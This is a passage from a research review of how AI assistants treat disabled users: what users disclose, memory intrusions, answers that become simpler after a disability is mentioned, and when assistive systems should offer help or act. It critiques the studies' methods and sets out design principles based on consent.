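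The study also supports the argument for automatic adaptation. Eight of the nine participants said that using the menu for every chart would not be worth the effort. Most of the screen-reader users found the menu cumbersome, and one participant almost never changed the default settings on anything. These were professionals who knew the subject well, so other people would probably be less willing to make the effort. Several participants also worried that designers would use the menu as an excuse to publish inaccessible charts and leave users to repair them, which is the burden that Wobbrock and colleagues set out to remove.

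All nine participants wanted to save their settings, and several wanted to use them in other programs. A profile that worked across sites would save users a lot of work, but it could disclose as much as screen-reader detection does, so it would need similar permission. Its advantage is that it would contain the user's own choices, such as larger text and shorter descriptions, without a diagnosis.

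## What AI assistants do once they know of a disability

An assistant that knows its user is blind can describe every picture properly without being reminded. It can also bring up her blindness when she asks about pensions, or overlook it and tell her to look at the red line on a chart. Disabled users describe both kinds of mistake, often from the same assistant. Experiments have tested whether mentioning a disability makes answers simpler or less accurate, but some of their main figures would look much the same even if mentioning it had no such effect.

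Taheri and colleagues conducted the fullest interviews, asking 12 disabled adults in the United States what they tell ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants. Eight reported more than one kind of disability. The lead researcher, who uses a wheelchair, did the interviews herself and told participants about her disability. This probably made them more open, but she sometimes offered her own experiences as examples, which may have steered a few answers.

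### What people tell an assistant

When the interviewer asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they give it. One blind participant mentions using a screen reader and asks the assistant to leave out extra punctuation such as asterisks. Another participant wants computer commands in a box that is easy to copy from. A wheelchair user asks for accessible outings but has never named the underlying condition, because it never seemed necessary.

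Five participants had told an assistant their diagnosis, either because the task was medical or because they expected this to save them some explaining. One of them has spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, and assumed the assistant would infer that they can't stand. But when they asked about a medicine, it warned them not to stand up too quickly. Saying "I can't stand" would have left the assistant less to infer. A participant with hearing loss hadn't told assistants about it, because typing already works well for them.

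Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant than to tell people. One has had ride-hailing drivers cancel after learning that their passenger was blind. Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because a company stores the conversation. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if the images went to a technology company. Someone who readily mentions an access need in a chat may therefore object to the company keeping a record of it.

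### Facts that come back in the wrong place

Seven participants liked assistants to remember their disability or facts about their body. A blind participant complained that their smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind". For people who type slowly, not having to repeat this information saves physical effort as well as annoyance.

The same feature can make an assistant keep repeating advice because of one remark. A power wheelchair user with muscular dystrophy told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The first reminder might have been useful, but the user has given up correcting the assistant and scrolls past the last line of every answer.

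While another participant was planning a trip, the assistant recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company in every answer. A third receives disability benefits and gets unrequested warnings about losing them. Assistants also applied facts to the wrong person or subject. One participant does research for clients, and an assistant recorded them as working for organisations they had only asked about. The wheelchair user with the bottle cap asked where to have dinner with a friend, and the assistant said the restaurant didn't fit a diet they had discussed elsewhere.

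Participants didn't always object when an assistant brought up a remembered fact. One said it was fine if the fact was relevant, but wanted the assistant to explain why it was mentioning it. Others limited or corrected what assistants knew about them. The wheelchair user has separate accounts for work and personal life, because they find it easier to correct an assistant that knows too little than one that has mixed things up. One participant regularly asks each assistant what it knows about them, finds the answer about 90% right, and corrects the rest. Another uses ChatGPT without an account and explains their needs again every time. These were experienced users, several of whom worked in software or assistive technology, so other people would probably find such workarounds harder.

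### Limits that assistants ignore

Five participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limit they had told it about. When the wheelchair user with muscular dystrophy mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. A participant with a spinal cord injury can curl their biceps, but the assistant suggests exercises that need working wrists. Another had stated in the assistant's standing instructions that they use a wheelchair and an eye tracker, and still got suggestions that wouldn't work for them.

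One participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, had a different complaint. When they asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs constructive feedback, it told them, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. The reply reflected the access need accurately but treated it as a weakness to overcome, much as rehabilitation staff once told people to keep climbing the stairs.

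The three participants who described the bottle cap, the taxi company and the benefits warnings were all among the five whose limits an assistant had ignored. Twelve interviews can't show how often either mistake happens, and participants relied on memory. Taheri and colleagues also name products without giving model versions, so some incidents may involve models that companies have since replaced. But the overlap is good evidence that an assistant can overuse what it knows about someone and still fail to use it when it matters.

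### Controls, and whether an assistant should ask

The interviewer suggested several ways to control memory, including a button on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it. Four of the eight participants who discussed the button rejected it. The wheelchair user with muscular dystrophy explained that they couldn't say in advance when a fact would be relevant. For example, a caregiver's help with bottles matters only on some evenings, and nobody can know which ones when they first mention it.

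Participants differed in which other ideas they liked. One participant wanted the assistant to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account. Another wanted time limits and a "Dump my memory" button. The participant who gets the benefits warnings wanted to declare themselves an expert and switch such warnings off. Five people discussed being able to see what an assistant had stored, or where it got a fact, and all five liked the idea. The participant whom ChatGPT told to take criticism better said more control would help only "if AI were not so ableist".

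No participant suggested without prompting that an assistant should ask about disability. The wheelchair user who has never named their condition said they would have answered if the assistant had asked. A blind participant was uncomfortable with questions that build a profile. The researchers conclude that assistants should not ask about disability, because no participant wanted a profiling question and people prefer to disclose only what a task requires.

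That is a sensible default, but there is little evidence for it. Asking about disability was not among the designs the interviewer proposed, so participants had little reason to bring it up, and the two who did comment disagreed. The conclusion also shouldn't extend to questions about the task. Some participants already tell assistants to ask questions before answering, to avoid bad answers. An assistant can ask about an access need without asking for a diagnosis, for example with "Do you want this read word for word?"

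### Whether disclosure makes answers simpler

A disabled user can tell that advice to take a walk doesn't suit her. She would find it much harder to notice that an answer was less thorough than the one a non-disabled person would have received, because she never sees the other answer. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference by asking AI models the same questions with and without disclosing a disability.

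The experiment used 500 demanding questions, 50 in each of ten subjects from physics to sports, and 26 disclosures. Ten disclosures were single sentences placed before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility". The other 16 were earlier exchanges in the same chat, such as a request for help with screen-reader settings. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each question without a disclosure and with each of the 26, producing 65,000 pairs of answers.

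When asked to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which traders use to price options, the assistant did so step by step if the user had not disclosed a disability. If the user had earlier asked about screen-reader settings, the assistant used no equations, compared an option to an insurance policy, and offered to go into the mathematics. Other answers hardly changed. For example, a user who had mentioned coding by voice got an explanation of a blood-pressure drug that was just as technical as the one given without a disclosure.

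The researchers built two indices, both running from 0 to 1, with higher figures meaning a greater loss. The Epistemic Accessibility Response Score (EARS) measures lost content:

- **Notation (45%):** equations, Greek letters and other mathematical symbols
- **Coverage (30%):** technically rigorous sentences that have no close match in the answer after disclosure
- **Specialist terms (15%):** words from a list for each field
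- **Linking words (10%):** words such as "therefore" and "hence"

The Infantilization Bias Index (IBI) combines EARS (60%) with a measure of patronising tone (40%), based on features such as added analogies and offers to simplify. The average EARS was 0.340 and the average IBI was 0.229. Every model had a positive IBI, from 0.160 for GPT-OSS to 0.263 for Gemma.

The researchers also showed 100 people with a background in the subject pairs of answers in random order, without saying which answer followed a disclosure. When asked which answer gave better access to the knowledge they wanted, raters chose the one given without disclosure 82.4% of the time, chose the other 3.6% of the time, and rated the two equal 14.0% of the time.

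### How much of the loss could be chance

A language model's answers vary even when the question stays the same. Upadhyay and colleagues took only one answer for each condition, and their formulas count a loss of notation, specialist terms or linking words but set any gain to zero. For notation, the formula is:

loss = max(0, 1 − density after disclosure ÷ density without disclosure)

Suppose a model's two answers have notation densities of 8 and 6, and disclosure has no effect, so either answer is equally likely to be the one given after disclosure. If the density falls from 8 to 6, the loss is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. If it rises from 6 to 8, the formula gives 0 instead of a negative number. The average loss is therefore 0.125, all of it from ordinary variation.

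The coverage measure has a similar problem. Two good answers to the same question may explain different points, but each rigorous sentence that appears only in the first counts as a loss. Rigorous sentences that appear only in the second do not offset that loss.

The researchers report that their confidence intervals exclude zero, but this is weak evidence because an index that can hardly go below zero will have a positive average whenever answers differ. They also suggest that averaging over many pairs reduces the problem of taking single samples. Averaging makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. A better check would be to ask each question twice without any disclosure, score one answer against the other, and see how much higher the disclosure scores are. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports this comparison.

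Some of the evidence holds despite this objection. Reading level, which can rise or fall, dropped by an average of 0.86 of a school grade (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.21). The average loss of notation in physics, 0.804, is also too large to be due to chance alone, unless the researchers scored an unrepresentative selection of pairs. If two answers come in random order, the second has less notation at most half the time, and the loss can't exceed 1, so chance can't produce an average above 0.5.

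The difference may have a cause other than prejudice about ability. Most of the disclosures came in an earlier exchange, while the comparison answers came from a fresh chat, so a previous conversation about anything practical might have made the answers more conversational. A comparison chat that began with a question about printer settings would test this. Models may also have written formulas out in words for people who use screen readers, which changes the format more than the physics. That would not explain dropping equations for a wheelchair user. With notation left out of EARS, physics fell from first to seventh among the ten subjects.

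The human ratings avoid the problem with zeros because raters could prefer either answer. But the supplement doesn't explain how the researchers chose the pairs. If they picked pairs with high scores on their indices, the 82.4% describes the worst cases. The percentages for this question also fit 250 answers, not the 300 evaluations reported. The overall coverage loss is reported as 0.695, but the figures for the ten subjects average about 0.43, and only art exceeds 0.695.

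The study shows that an assistant can give a much simpler answer after a user discloses a disability, and its physics results probably reflect a real effect. It doesn't establish how much the average disabled user loses.

It is also hard to tell how far the results apply to current assistants. The five models in the main test were GPT-OSS, Mistral-14B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, and versions of Qwen and Gemma that the paper doesn't specify. A smaller check covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of GPT-5.2 and two of Gemini 3, using 66 combinations of question and disclosure that had produced high scores in the main test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, DeepSeek-R1 has successors, and nobody seems to have published a retest.

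### Questions that mention a disability

In 2023, disabled people in focus groups run by Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues found language models' output about disability subtly offensive and reductive, as Taheri and colleagues recount. Later researchers tried to measure such problems across many models.

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) compared 21 models' answers to 234 ordinary questions with their answers to 2,106 versions that mentioned one of nine kinds of disability. For example, they asked how parents can support children's education at home, then asked the same about children with vision impairments. They counted how often the answer about disability scored at least 5% worse. Another AI model rated the answers' quality, including accuracy, and two automatic tools rated their tone.

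Quality fell in 49% of cases for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the share ranged from 23% to 57% across all the models. Larger models generally gave more accurate answers, but their tone was no better. Between 47% and 62% of answers scored worse on the two measures of tone. Those figures are much less alarming than they look because the method counts only drops, so up to half the answers would score lower by chance even if mentioning a disability made no difference.

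The fall in quality is better supported. Panda and colleagues also compared average quality scores, which lets gains offset losses, and all 21 models averaged lower on the questions about disability. But those questions are often harder, because a good answer has to cover everything the ordinary answer does and add something specific. Many also concern someone other than the user, such as a pupil or a patient, so they test what a model knows about disability more than how it treats a disabled user.

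Some of the mistakes were clear errors, however hard the question was. Models recommended captions to people with vision impairments and screen readers to people with hearing impairments, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. These models took the disability into account but offered the wrong help, like the waitress who offered to take a stranger to the toilet. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors, and no one seems to have published a repeat of this test either.

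Models can also misjudge what disabled people find offensive. In 2025, Mahika Phutane, Ananya Seelam and Aditya Vashistha reported that disabled people found AI explanations of ableism "cold, calculated, and condescending". *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) then compared how eight models and 175 disabled people in the United States and India rated ableist comments. Four American models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, rated the comments as more harmful than disabled people did. Four Indian models tended to underrate the harm. All eight rated the same comments as less harmful in Hindi.

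A later study's results were more favorable to AI. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked more than 100 disabled people to compare GPT-4o's notes on ableist passages with notes compiled from other disabled people. Participants agreed with both equally. They preferred the AI's notes for their consistency and accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones. The same model may therefore explain ableism well and still respond poorly to someone who mentions a disability.

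### Why one dial cannot fix both mistakes

A company might make its assistant use facts about disability less often after complaints about the bottle cap, or more often after complaints about the suggested walk. Either change would correct one mistake but make the other more common.

Suppose a user's disability is relevant to 20 out of every 100 answers. In the first three rows of the table, the assistant can't tell which 20, and the company makes it take the disability into account more and more often. In the last row, the assistant can usually tell when the disability is relevant.

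| How often the assistant uses the fact | Relevant answers that leave it out | Irrelevant answers that include it |
|---|---|---|
| In 10% of all answers | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| In 50% of all answers | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| In 90% of all answers | 2 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| In 90% of relevant answers and 5% of others | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

Real assistants do better than chance at judging relevance, so the trade-off is less severe than in the first three rows. But an assistant can reduce both intrusions and omissions only by improving that judgement. Otherwise, using a fact more often will produce more intrusions, and using it less often will produce more omissions.

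Research on chatbot memory that doesn't focus on disability supports this. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots with memory avoid bringing up irrelevant personal facts, agreeing with false statements and repeating themselves. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The memory systems often retrieved stored facts that had nothing to do with the question, and the models then gave those facts more attention than the question.

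One memory system, Mem0, did badly at both recalling facts and avoiding overuse of memories. When Hu and colleagues used it with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 6.1 on a test of recalling facts, where the best system scored 77.9, and 46.3 for avoiding overuse, where the same model without memory scored 83.1. The set-up may partly explain the very low recall score, but the results show that poor recall doesn't prevent intrusive use of memory. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the stored memories, which reduced overuse only a little and often made useful personalisation worse.

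In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on simulated digital lives based on social media records. They found that adding memory could increase overuse in some models and reduce it in others.

A single setting also combines kinds of help that a user may want in very different amounts. Panda and colleagues gave two models a list of assistive technologies sorted by impairment. With the list, one of them, a small Mistral model, gave better answers about speech impairments in five of six subject areas but slightly worse answers about vision impairments in all six. Individual users may also want some kinds of help and not others. The participant who is tired of warnings about benefits was pleased when an assistant remembered their body weight while discussing a dose of medicine.

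A blind physicist may want the full derivation, with equations that her screen reader can read aloud. She needs a lot of help with the format but none with the difficulty. If a single setting controls both kinds of help, raising it adds readable equations and a simplifying comparison with insurance policies, and lowering it removes both, so no level gives her the answer she asked for.

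## How an AI assistant can offer help without taking over

The blind physicist could get readable equations without the insurance comparison if the assistant offered her the change of format and left the rest of the answer alone. The ask-before-helping norm already describes how a person should make such an offer. For software, it comes down to six rules:

- Offer a specific change to the task.
- Don't name or hint at an impairment.
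- Put the offer to the person herself, not to her companions or colleagues.
- Act only on a yes.
- Make it easy to refuse.
- Don't repeat an offer she has declined unless something has changed.

Research with disabled users mostly supports these rules, but some of the people in it were frustrated because a system waited to be asked.

### Specific offers that need no diagnosis

A woman who worked for a human rights organisation guessed from a colleague's behaviour that he might be neurodivergent, meaning that he had a condition such as autism or ADHD. She began texting him reminders about deadlines. Later she learned that he used a wheelchair because of a mobility impairment, so the reminders didn't help with his actual needs. If she had asked whether he wanted a reminder before the next deadline, he could have said no, and she wouldn't have had to guess whether he was neurodivergent.

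She was one of 18 people Jung, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence*. All of them worked in teams of disabled and non-disabled people, and ten were disabled. The researchers showed them storyboards of four imaginary AI tools for online teamwork. In one, a blind worker named Taylor mentions in a team chat that she is having trouble with the images in some slides. Her colleague Noah starts typing "I'll take care of that." Before he sends it, the AI privately suggests that he ask which images she needs help with.

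An assistant working directly with Taylor could ask her the same question. The question is about the images and doesn't mention her sight, so it follows Taheri and colleagues' advice that assistants shouldn't ask about disability. It would also suit a sighted colleague whose images had failed to load.

But participants had doubts about an AI rewording Noah's message. The woman who had sent the reminders worried that repeated rewording could give colleagues "a warped idea of the kind of person you are". Noah had not asked for help with his wording either.

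### Asking her first, and in private

Another storyboard tested who should receive the offer. Riley, who has a chronic illness and ADHD, has noted in her accessibility profile that working alongside colleagues helps her stay on track. She tells two teammates in a chat that she might forget to update a draft. The AI privately offers her a reminder, and she accepts. It then privately asks the teammates to consider offering her a joint working session and tells them the idea comes from her stated preference. They offer, she accepts, and the AI puts the session in the calendar.

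Participants were generally more comfortable with the reminder than with the messages to teammates or the scheduling. The reminder left the decision with Riley, while the other steps involved more people and could commit her to help she didn't want that day. Her saved preference was a form of standing consent, but participants didn't think it covered contacting other people now. A blind participant said she wanted the person who needs the help to stay in control, and didn't want the AI to assume it should schedule something.

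The size of the favour mattered too. One non-disabled participant would be happy for an AI to ask her to turn on captions, but she would rather talk to Riley if Riley wanted an hour of her time. Disabled participants also worried about who could see their needs. A programme manager with attention deficit disorder feared that a request for support could come up in her performance review, though she thought the same tools would be very helpful at her university.

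A third storyboard comes closer to what these participants wanted. Casey, who has ADHD, is in a meeting where the facilitator is showing several documents on screen. The AI asks him privately whether he wants help requesting copies. After he says yes, it asks whether to send the request to the whole group, a trusted colleague or the facilitator.

Participants were reacting to drawings, so their responses don't show what they would do with a working tool in a busy week. Jung and colleagues report a general pattern without saying how many participants held each view. They also chose mainly private, text-based tools after six people in an earlier round preferred them, so the 18 participants never judged a bolder design. None of the ten disabled participants reported a motor impairment, so the study leaves out many of the people who are slow to answer an offer because of one.

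An offer can also become public by accident. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how Weinberg, who has a speech impairment, types on his phone and shows people the screen. After he added AI text suggestions, people could read them before he had decided whether to use them. Some treated the suggestions as his own words, and a friend said he was always wondering whether Weinberg or the AI was talking. The suggestions also brought up his religious background in conversations unrelated to religion. To keep offers private, designers therefore have to consider who can see or hear the device.

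### Whether an unasked offer feels threatening

Asking first may protect a person's control without making the help feel less threatening. In two experiments, Harari and Amir (2025, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*) asked American full-time workers to imagine preparing a presentation for work. Participants then rated how much the help made them feel their competence was in question ("self-threat") and how willing they would be to accept it.

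The first experiment had 761 participants. The researchers randomly varied whether the help came from ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor, and whether the participant had asked for it. Higher threat scores are worse.

| Helper | Threat when asked | Threat when not asked | Willingness when asked | Willingness when not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 6.24 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 5.43 | 4.91 |

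Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT (F(1, 757) = 49.34, p < .001, partial η² = .061), but the increase was about three times as large for the colleague. Requested help felt more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that accepting a colleague's help is easier because people expect to return the favour, and that this expectation doesn't apply to software.

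The second experiment, with 571 participants, used an imaginary assistant built into PowerPoint. It compared requested help with an unrequested offer, which included the question "Would you like me to proceed?", and with unrequested help the assistant had already given. Average threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the help already given. Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help. Asking first didn't make the assistant less threatening than going ahead, and the small difference between the two could easily be chance (p = .518).

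This result counts against expecting a confirmation button to solve everything, but it is weaker evidence against asking first than it seems. The offer began "Hey, let me help you with this", which presumed the worker needed help before asking, and then told the worker to upload the data. In the other version, the assistant had already used the data and attached a draft, so the worker got more for less effort and could ignore the draft without repairing any slides. No participant read about an assistant that overwrote their work or carried on after a refusal, so the experiment didn't test the software equivalent of pushing someone's wheelchair without permission.

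The researchers also didn't recruit disabled people in particular. Someone who has spent years fending off strangers' help might find an unasked offer more threatening than these workers did, or might mind a pop-up much less than a hand on her arm. The experiments measured how people felt about imagined help, and designers would learn much more from a version with disabled participants and a working assistant.

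### When blind users want the assistant to speak first

Blind people testing live video assistants have complained that the assistants take too little initiative. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) asked eight blind or low-vision people to try a feature that OpenAI had released in December 2024. The user points a phone camera at the surroundings and talks to ChatGPT about them. The tasks included telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room and locating the stairs.

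None of the eight people could get ChatGPT to keep describing what was in view, though all of them tried. One man said he would turn a bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when the main label was readable. It agreed, but he turned the bottle all the way round without hearing anything and concluded that the label was unreadable. A woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

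These users had asked for help, but they wanted to ask only once. A user who asks an assistant to say when a label is readable consents to its speaking up without being asked again, until that task is done. An assistant that can't do this should say so, because a blind user may take its silence to mean that the label isn't readable yet. For the same reason, it should say when it starts and stops watching, much as Kavanagh teaches helpers to announce themselves and say goodbye.

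ChatGPT described a staircase behind one participant when there wasn't one, and its answers sometimes relied on users being able to check things by sight. More initiative would not have fixed these mistakes. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better. Participants in *Audo-Sight* (2026), a test of another AI guide with eight legally blind people, also wanted continuous updates on long, straight walks. An instruction to "walk straight" isn't enough, because a small error in direction grows with distance.

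An unasked description can also tell people what they might want to ask about. Be My AI, which describes photographs for blind people, gives a description as soon as it receives a picture. The 11 blind users in *Say It My Way* (2026) often found these descriptions long, broad or insufficient for the task. But one learned from a description that a sofa had several decorative pillows on it, then asked what colour they were. Only 8.79% of the users' questions were about what something was, compared with 44% in an older collection of blind people's questions about photographs. The researchers think the automatic descriptions may explain the difference.

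An assistant should decide what to volunteer based on what the user is doing. In Chang and colleagues' study, a man looking for the stairs wanted ChatGPT to mention a sign for them without being asked. People walking down a hallway with a cane rarely asked about obstacles the cane would find. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study of blind and low-vision people, recommends that an assistant first identify the user's goal, state it back, and then volunteer only the important facts relevant to it. Someone who is cooking might want ingredient names but not a description of the whole kitchen. One participant in the diary study objected when the AI called a scene a "warm setting" because she didn't want an app telling her how to feel.

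### Text suggestions that are easy to ignore

People who type to speak have a strong reason to want help before they ask for it. They usually produce 12 to 18 words a minute, according to figures cited by Weinberg and colleagues, while ordinary speech runs at 125 to 185. As a result, the conversation may have moved on before they finish typing a joke.

In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 people who communicate through devices tried live suggestions from a language model, using them to extend short replies, answer questions about themselves and ask for assistance. Participants thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but felt it was important for the phrases to reflect their own style. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024), a study of humour, some users gave up a degree of authorship to make a comment in time, while others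 worried about authenticity.

The benefit depends on how much time and effort each keystroke takes. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested a system that expands heavily abbreviated text. Two people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, typed 29% to 60% faster with their eyes using this system than using their usual kind of keyboard. The system had a relatively small effect on overall speed for 19 people who typed by hand on a phone.

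Weinberg tested a more personal system on himself. He collected seven months of his own conversations, used them to train a language model, then relied on it for three months. When he pressed the space bar after a word, a continuation could appear in grey after the cursor. He could accept all of it or only the first few words, and if he kept typing, the suggestion disappeared. A button at the top of the screen turned the suggestions off.

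He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%, and in 114 of those 153 he took every word the system offered. By an ordinary measure of accuracy, its suggestions were nearly always wrong, yet on average he rated its helpfulness 3.61 out of 5 and his control over his voice 3.94. He could tolerate so many unwanted suggestions because he refused them by simply continuing what he was doing, whereas a system that made him close a box for each message with a refused suggestion would have had him close 6,411 boxes.

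He could refuse suggestions, but they still made him feel less in control when he was rushing at an airport. He got 130 of them while typing 134 words and rejected them all. He also turned the feature off on a camping trip because a poor connection made it too slow. Weinberg and colleagues didn't measure the effort of reading suggestions, and he can use a full keyboard. Someone who types with her eyes has to look away from the keys to read a suggestion, so she may want fewer of them.

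### Sharing control with a robot or wheelchair

A robot arm is already moving when it helps, unlike a text suggestion, which does nothing until the user accepts it. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) had 24 wheelchair users, nearly all with limited use of their arms, steer a robot arm to pick up objects at a trade fair in Düsseldorf. The system worked out the most useful directions of movement at each moment, and the user chose among them with a joystick, buttons or head movements. The researchers then asked participants how much automation they would like, from 1 (manual control) to 10 (full autonomy). Participants most often chose the middle of the scale, and nobody chose the highest levels.

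The results for a self-steering wheelchair were similar. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), 15 people preferred to share control with the chair, six preferred to steer it themselves and none preferred to let it steer alone. Those who had used a joystick or a wheelchair before were more likely to want manual control, so a designer who tested the chair only on newcomers might give experienced drivers more help than they want. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) cites an earlier study in which powered-wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries also wanted to keep as much control as possible.

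How much help people want can change during a task. Someone reaching for a cup, for example, may want help moving across the table but not with the last few centimetres. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites evidence that the amount of help people want depends on how hard the task seems and how well the robot predicts what they are trying to do. The researchers therefore let users adjust the assistance at any point.

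Feeding robots are the best case for acting without a spoken yes. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses sensors in a pair of glasses to decide when to offer each bite. The sensors detect head movement, chewing and speech, so the robot can wait while the person is busy and bring the next bite when she seems ready. Seventeen people compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them at fixed intervals.

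Having to signal for every bite interrupts a conversation, and participants said the glasses spared them that effort. In 11 of the 15 comments about control, people said they felt in control because the robot responded to them. One participant with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal." But only two of the 17 participants had motor impairments. The robot also sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so it needed watching.

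The inference works fairly well because chewing is direct evidence that someone doesn't want another bite yet. A second robot in the same paper relied on more doubtful evidence, adjusting its speed and distance according to signs of discomfort in people's faces. None of the 26 people who tried it had a motor impairment, and a system like this could easily misread someone whose condition affects their face.

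Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as a user's perception that her behaviour influences the robot. That perception is valuable, but it won't stop the robot from bringing the spoon at the wrong moment. A person who can't push the robot's arm away needs a stop signal that she can give with her mouth full, and the robot has to obey it every time.

### When permission in advance is enough

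An assistant that keeps asking whether to help is most burdensome for people who type slowly. Suppose a woman types 15 words a minute and answers an offer with "No thanks, I can manage it myself." Typing those seven words takes her 28 seconds, while saying them would take someone about three. If she got ten offers a day, she would spend nearly five minutes typing refusals.

She gains most from one-tap answers, and from not having to answer at all when silence can safely count as no. Beyond that, whether the assistant should ask each time depends on how hard its mistakes are to undo. Let *p* be the chance that she wants a change, *a* the time it takes to answer an offer, and *u* the time it takes to notice and reverse an unwanted change. Asking costs her *a* every time. Acting first costs her (1 − *p*) × *u* on average, so it saves her time only if:

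(1 − *p*) × *u* < *a*

If she can answer in 2 seconds but would take 20 to undo the change, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure before acting saves her time. If answering takes 10 seconds, it needs to be only 50% sure. With Weinberg's grey text, *u* is close to zero, so a system that was usually wrong could still be worth having.

The formula counts only time, so it leaves out how she feels when someone overrules her. It also doesn't justify an assistant's acting if she hasn't agreed to that kind of help. Once she has agreed, the formula helps show when the assistant can act without asking again.

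| Action | Is standing consent enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a sign for the stairs she is looking for | Yes, until she finds them | She set the goal and can ignore the remark. |
| Showing predicted text on her screen | Yes, if she can turn it off | Typing removes it. |
| Holding back a spoon while she chews | Yes | A wrong guess only delays the next bite. |
| Bringing the spoon to her mouth | Only with a reliable stop signal | A wrong guess could hurt her. |
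| Asking her colleagues to help | No | It reveals a need, and nobody can take that back. |
| Sending predicted words in her name | No | Other people will take them as hers. |

Jung and colleagues' participants also valued saved information about their needs. One participant with ADHD liked the idea of a profile because she wouldn't have to explain her situation to each colleague. This is consistent with participants' reluctance to let the AI contact Riley's teammates. An assistant can use a saved preference to work out what to offer, and often how to do something the user has already asked for, but the preference doesn't establish whether she wants help at a given moment.

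Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, point out that frequent requests for confirmation can interrupt the task, and that a system shouldn't treat one dismissal as a permanent preference. An assistant can avoid both problems by offering again only when the task or place has changed, or when the user says something new. Harari and Amir suggest letting people postpone offers, undo changes easily and choose how much initiative an assistant takes in each kind of task. These are sensible ideas, but their experiments didn't test them.

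### What the developers' documents ask for

Companies that make AI assistants have published similar principles. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists human agency among five values and treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and not to be condescending about their ability to do so. Anthropic also warns against assuming a user's age from inconclusive signs, and the same reasoning applies to guessing that a user has a disability.

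In both documents, the companies also ask the models to care about people's wellbeing, but a carer who takes over the buttons on a cardigan could say she was doing so out of the same concern. Such general principles leave a lot to the assistant's judgement in each conversation. They also describe what the companies intend, which may differ from what their products do.

### Slow typing full of errors

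Suppose a woman asks an assistant on her phone to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler. Her message takes four minutes to type and contains doubled letters, missing spaces and the word "boiker". She may have a tremor, be tired after a night shift, or be using a phone with tiny keys. Chat assistants usually receive only the finished message, so this one could detect the mistakes but not how long she took to type, unless the app also recorded her typing speed.

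Each cause needs a different remedy. A keyboard that ignores repeated touches might help with a tremor, saving the draft until tomorrow might help with tiredness, and turning the phone sideways might help with small keys. Dictation could help with all three, but not if she is on a quiet train or has a speech impairment. The assistant can't tell which of these applies and doesn't need to know.

The assistant can start by reading "boiker" as "boiler" and writing the letter she asked for. If it needs more information, it can ask questions she can answer with a tap, such as whether she has any hot water. This helps her whatever causes her typos, and it also helps people who type well. If she wrote that the heating failed on "the 11" and the assistant suspects she typed an extra 1 by accident, it should check whether she meant the 1st or the 11th, because the date matters in a complaint. It shouldn't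 make the letter simpler or meeker, since it can't tell from her typing how well she understands tenancy law.

The assistant could then make one offer below the draft: "I can give you choices to tap for the rest of this. Use them?" The offer describes a change and doesn't mention her mistakes. She can tap yes or no. If she ignores the offer and keeps typing, the assistant should take that as a no.

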